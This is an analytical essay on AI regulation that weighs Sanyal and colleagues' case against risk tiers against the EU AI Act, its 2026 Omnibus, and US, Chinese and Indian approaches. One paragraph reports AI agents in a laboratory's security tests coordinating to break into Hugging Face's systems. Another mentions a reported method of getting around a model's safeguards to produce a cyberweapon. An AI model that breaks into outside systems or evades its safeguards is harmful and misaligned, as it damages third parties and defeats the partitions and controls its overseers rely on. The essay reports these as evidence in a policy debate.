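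All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 51 adds a class of models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while training one with 120 billion weights on the same data takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

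Critics object to the threshold because those two models differ little in how dangerous they are. Defossez and Napier expect developers to design models that stay under it, and note that some small models perform so well that computing power is a poor guide to risk.

The threshold is only a presumption, however. The Commission can change it by delegated act, and it can designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that worries it, and a provider can ask for a designation to be reconsidered after six months. Defossez and Napier know that the Commission has these powers but call their use "regulatory firefighting", because the law would always be reacting. The description is fair, but a regulator who cannot foresee the next danger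 has few alternatives to reacting quickly.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce EU-wide risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and attack. The Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products other companies build on it. These provisions come closer than any other part of the Act to addressing the cascades Sanyal has in mind. But they cover only the most capable models, and the security software in the outage case could cause chaos with a model thousands of times smaller.

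### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) describes its changes as the first amendments to the Act since 2024. These are the main dates before and after it:

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
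| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under product safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk rules because standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards and member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessors the rules depend on. It did not say that it had misjudged which uses were dangerous, and it left every use in Annex III unchanged. The delay is therefore weak evidence for Sanyal's claim that nobody can know the risks. It better supports the objection that the law requires so much before sale that it needs a large bureaucracy, which was not ready.

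In one amendment, the EU does concede that it drew a boundary in the wrong place. The Omnibus says the old definition of a safety component risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. Software that only serves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that sends lifts to the busiest floors to shorten queues should no longer be high-risk, while one that stops a lift from moving with its doors open remains high-risk. The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

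The new ban on apps that undress people in photographs is the clearest sign that the tiers can change. The 2024 Act required people who publish deepfakes to label them, but it did not ban these apps. In an article accepted in March 2026, Defossez and Napier called this a failure to deal with one of AI's most heinous foreseeable abuses. By July the EU had banned systems built for this purpose, along with general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. A product can therefore fall into the top tier because of how it behaves, whatever purpose the company advertised.

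As Defossez and Napier say, the abuse was foreseeable, so complexity does not explain why the Act originally left it out. Legislators could have banned these apps in 2024. When they did act, the Omnibus went from Commission proposal to adoption in less than eight months. That is quick for the EU, though still a long wait for people whose pictures were already circulating.

The delay also widens an exemption for products already on sale. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, in August 2030. A private employer could be using the software well into the 2030s, and the provider would have a legal reason not to redesign it.

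## How the paper judges the United States and China, and whether its own proposal avoids risk classes

Sanyal and colleagues reject risk tiers but still want governments to regulate AI closely. They compare approaches by how much control the state takes, from self-regulation in the United States, through the EU's protection of fundamental rights, to complete state control in China, and they find fault with all of them. Their descriptions date from late 2023, and both the United States and China have since begun to sort AI systems in advance. Parts of the scheme that Sanyal and colleagues propose would also sort systems in advance.

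### Self-regulation in the United States

The paper's main evidence on the United States is a set of voluntary commitments from July 2023, in which leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information and invest in security. Sanyal and his co-authors call these commitments steps in the right direction, but object that they aren't legally binding, so nobody can enforce them when safety conflicts with profit. They also call the UK's approach laissez-faire, because the government asks existing regulators to apply principles that have no legal force.

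President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a 1950 defence law to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, but Sanyal and his co-authors treated it as largely advisory. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, so for a time the paper's description of the US approach was more accurate than when it was written. In July 2025, Business Today reported, Sanyal was still describing the US model as laissez-faire and reliant on lawsuits after the event.

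The US government changed course in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

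Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and criticises the order for applying no clear standard. Officials said that a method of getting around Fable's safeguards could produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

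The models returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing the model widely. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, called the result a de facto licensing system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October, he pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) that the government had still not published the voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

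Six companies have also signed an accord with the White House that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

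The paper's label still fits the accord. It also fits most everyday AI, since the federal government has no equivalent of the EU's duties for a company that sells hiring software. But it no longer fits the most powerful models, because the government has shown that it can take one off the market in an evening. The paper's concern was unenforceable promises. A newer problem is that the government enforces rules outsiders cannot read. The United States also now has its own risk class, based on a test of what a model can do, whereas most EU tiers depend on how people use a system.

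### State control in China

Sanyal and colleagues credit China with an early start and think it is better placed than any other country to regulate complex AI applications. But they object that officials make and apply the rules behind closed doors, and they argue that a system without outside feedback is prone to catastrophic breakdown.

Their evidence is the "likely lab-leak origin" of Covid-19, which they say in the executive summary demonstrates how direct bureaucratic control can fail. In the conclusion they call the leak only "potential". One of the three sources they cite for the claim is a news report about studies that point to an animal market in Wuhan instead. The origin remains disputed. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization said most of the available evidence favoured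 a spread from animals, but it could not rule out a leak without data that China had not shared.

The argument against China's model does not depend on whether the Covid-19 virus leaked from a laboratory. At the start of 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. This is a clear case of officials suppressing feedback they needed. A proven leak would be weaker evidence against China's model, because laboratories have leaked under other kinds of government. In 1978, for example, smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked in the same building.

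The paper also exaggerates the lack of feedback in China's AI rules. It describes a 2023 draft that required chatbots to produce accurate output, but its footnote links to the final version, which regulators had softened after public comment to require that providers take effective measures to improve accuracy. The internet regulator has since opened a public platform for complaints about AI, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). Public comments and complaints give officials information, but they do not let outsiders check what officials do with it, so the objection to secrecy still stands.

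That objection is awkward for one of the paper's own proposals. The paper describes how China makes developers register their algorithms with the state, explain how they trained them and submit a security self-assessment. It later calls a centralised national database of algorithms "crucial for regulatory compliance". The proposed database should be more transparent than China's, because it would be accompanied by open licences for core algorithms and a second register of unexpected events. But it would still be a national register of algorithms like China's, which had received more than 6,000 filings by mid-2026.

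China still has no general AI law. It has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, labelling, ethics reviews and companion chatbots, and several of these grade AI by risk. Services that can sway public opinion must file their algorithms and may need a security assessment. Some high-risk work, such as highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings, may need review by outside experts. The rules for companion chatbots provide for "tiered supervision", according to MLex's *China issues rules for companionship AI with tiered oversight*.

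A draft national standard would go much further. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026) explains that it would place each AI application at one of five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", according to the probability and severity of harm. An application that fits several levels would be placed at the strictest. The standard would be a recommendation, but Chinese regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies comply with binding law. "Bureaucratic control" therefore remains a fair label, but it doesn't reflect how far China has moved towards the EU's method. The draft also requires estimating the probability of harm, the part of the forecast that Sanyal has the best reasons to distrust.

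### The authors' five proposals

Sanyal and colleagues propose five principles in place of risk tiers:

1. **Guardrails and partitions.** Set technical limits on what an AI system may do, and build barriers between systems so that a failure in one cannot spread, much as firebreaks stop a forest fire.
2. **Overrides and chokepoints.** Let people halt or redirect an AI system, and require several authorised people to approve its most dangerous actions.
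3. **Transparency.** Open core algorithms to outside experts, publish standard factsheets on each system and audit systems regularly.
4. **Accountability.** Decide in advance who is liable for failures, and require incident reports.
5. **A specialist regulator.** Give one expert body a broad mandate, real-time monitoring tools and the national registry.

The proposed partitions avoid risk classes because they would apply to every system "regardless of the perceived risk". Liability and incident reporting can also apply without prior classification. This is an advantage in the case of AI security software that shuts down airports. The software would fall in the EU's lowest tier, but under the Indian scheme its developer would have to report the failure and bear liability for it, even though no official had thought the product dangerous.

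Other parts of the scheme do classify by risk. The paper's introduction calls for human oversight of "high-risk applications". Several people must approve "high-risk actions", so someone has to list those actions. Overrides are particularly for critical infrastructure, which is also on the EU's high-risk list. The section on accountability proposes "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level" and using the categories to model the safety of the whole ecosystem, although the authors write three pages later that they are "agnostic to risk assessment".

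They have a partial defence. Someone can tell that opening a dam's floodgates is high-risk by considering what the water would do, without predicting how the AI will behave. The risk levels for applications may also be only inputs to a simulation and carry no legal duties. But the EU's tiers can rely on severity in the same way, and a regulator that has graded every application will be under pressure to use the grades.

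Cost is a harder problem for the proposal. The paper calls for mandatory factsheets and periodic audits but sets no threshold below which systems are exempt. If these duties apply to every system, a small company that makes computer-controlled opponents for video games must pay for audits that the AI Act would not require. If harmless products are exempt, somebody must decide in advance which products are harmless. Keeping the universal duties very light would avoid this problem, but hospitals and power grids would then need a separate rule.

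### What stock market regulation can teach

Sanyal's model for the specialist regulator is the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which supervises the country's stock markets. In the July 2025 interview, he said that regulating the market did not require knowing where a share price was going, and he thought the path of AI was no more predictable.

Sanyal's best example is the circuit breaker. Indian exchanges halt trading when a main share index moves by 10%, whatever the cause, so regulators don't need to know what starts a crash, but they do need a number to monitor. A controller on an electricity grid has such numbers, including voltage and frequency, and a regulator could set limits for them. When hiring software starts rejecting parents, no similar measure shows it immediately, and by the time someone has gathered the statistics, other applicants have been hired.

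Market regulators also judge risk in advance. The paper's list of useful market tools includes margin requirements, the deposits that traders must put up against possible losses. Exchanges demand larger deposits for shares whose prices swing more, so they have to estimate how far a price might move, though not in which direction.

Bank regulation is a closer parallel to the AI Act. The paper does not discuss it, and the comparison here extends the paper's analogy rather than reporting a published reply to Sanyal. A bank must fund part of its assets with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Before 2008, US banks calculated the basic requirement by multiplying an asset's value by a risk weight and then by 8%.

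| Asset worth $100 million | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company loans | 100% | $8 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Top-rated securities made from mortgages | 20% | $1.6 million |

A bank could therefore hold 60% less capital by selling its mortgages and buying top-rated securities made from other mortgages. Many banks held such securities when US house prices fell. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that the rating agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

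This is better evidence for Sanyal than anything in his paper's chapter on finance. The officials had put an asset in a low-risk class, which increased the danger by encouraging banks to buy the same thing. A low tier in the AI Act could do similar harm if companies built products to fit it and customers took the tier as a sign of safety.

Yet regulators kept the risk weights after the crisis. They revised them and added a minimum that does not depend on them, so a large bank must now hold capital of at least 3% of its total exposure, however safe its assets appear. Since 2011 they have also published a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and these banks must hold extra capital. A bank's score depends partly on its connections with other financial firms, which Sanyal says nobody has mapped for AI. India's central bank keeps its own list, which includes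 the State Bank of India. Financial regulation, which Sanyal holds up as a model, therefore responded to a disastrous classification by improving the classes and adding a safeguard for when they fail. AI law could do the same by imposing liability and incident reporting on everyone and adding stricter duties for dangerous uses.

### Matthan's objections

Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer whom the authors thank in their paper, welcomed treating AI as a complex adaptive system and supported a specialist regulator. But in *CAS Regulations for AI*, a column first published in the Indian newspaper Mint, he disagreed with most of the rest of the paper. The answers to him given here are ones the authors could make, not ones they have published.

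Matthan thinks partitions are virtually impossible because developers build AI in modules, with many products sharing the same lower layers. Engineers could isolate weapons or power grids, but they would have to build those systems from scratch. The authors can answer that products that share a design can still run in separate, sealed environments. In 2025 Sanyal also gave a more modest example of a partition, separating financial AI from the AI that runs infrastructure.

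That answer solves only part of the problem, because barriers between products do nothing about a defect they share. In the CrowdStrike failure, airports and banks had bought the same software, which failed in both places at once rather than spreading from one to the other. Firebreaks between them would not have helped, but releasing the update to a few customers first would have.

Partitions can also fail. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, describe an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a leading laboratory's security tests. About 700 of them worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. The incident strengthens the argument for partitions, but it also shows that they are much harder to build than Sanyal's paper suggests.

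On accountability, Matthan argues that there may be no single person responsible for a failure, because companies connect AI services to one another's products and tools such as Zapier let people with no coding skills combine them. But a law can assign liability without finding one person at fault. It could make the company that sells the final product compensate the victim, then let that company recover the money from its suppliers. This works less well when the person who combined the services is an amateur with no money.

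Matthan is also sceptical of human oversight because people are slower than machines and often biased, which was one reason for automating decisions. But overrides do not require a person to approve every decision. The paper allows engineers to build prohibitions into the algorithm, so a machine could stop itself and a person could decide whether to restart it. Matthan's objection remains strong against the chokepoints, where several people must agree before the AI acts. Chokepoints make sense only for rare and slow decisions, which would again have to be chosen in advance.

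Matthan's last objection is that explainable systems often perform worse. If an AI can spot a fatal disease in a scan more accurately than a doctor, he does not want to forgo it just because nobody can explain how it works. The paper's factsheets would partly address this concern, since a hospital could learn what data a system was trained on and how often it errs without needing an explanation of each diagnosis. Matthan accepts that explanations may be worth some loss of performance where life and liberty are at stake. This seems inconsistent with his example, because a patient with a fatal disease has their life at stake.

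### Liability and India's own choice

By June 2026 Sanyal was putting liability first. At a conference in New Delhi, reported in The Tribune's *India must bet on frugal innovation and vertical AI, not foundation models* (2026), he said that what works is skin in the game, with "identifiable actors who bear the consequences of failure". He also predicted that AI would eventually need global institutions like the International Monetary Fund or SWIFT, which banks use to send payment instructions.

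Of the five proposals, liability depends least on sorting by risk. Sanyal wants the law to settle who pays before anything goes wrong, which would spare victims the years of argument that can come with the American reliance on lawsuits he criticizes. Victims might still go unpaid, because the damage can exceed everything a developer owns. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost large US companies $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's revenue for the whole year. Unless the law also requires insurance, liability gives a developer no added reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay.

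India's government has mostly taken a different approach from Sanyal's. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) found that the IT ministry favoured light regulation while other officials wanted more, and it cited Sanyal's paper as an example of the second view. It also reported that the IT minister and the ministry's top civil servant supported a risk-based approach.

In November 2025 the ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines, which recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. They propose a coordinating group of government bodies and leave enforcement to existing regulators instead of creating a SEBI for AI. Like Sanyal's proposal, they cover incident reports and liability, but they would vary liability partly with the level of risk. They also call for a risk assessment framework designed for India and based on evidence of harm.

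Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the drafting committee, is also thanked in the 2024 paper. In September 2026, Ravindran and Joshi called the guidelines thoughtful but wanted India to add mandatory incident reporting, independent inspections and tiered rules for access to AI. Sanyal has asked for compulsory incident reports and audits since 2024, but the access tiers would require someone to decide in advance which systems are too dangerous to open to everyone.
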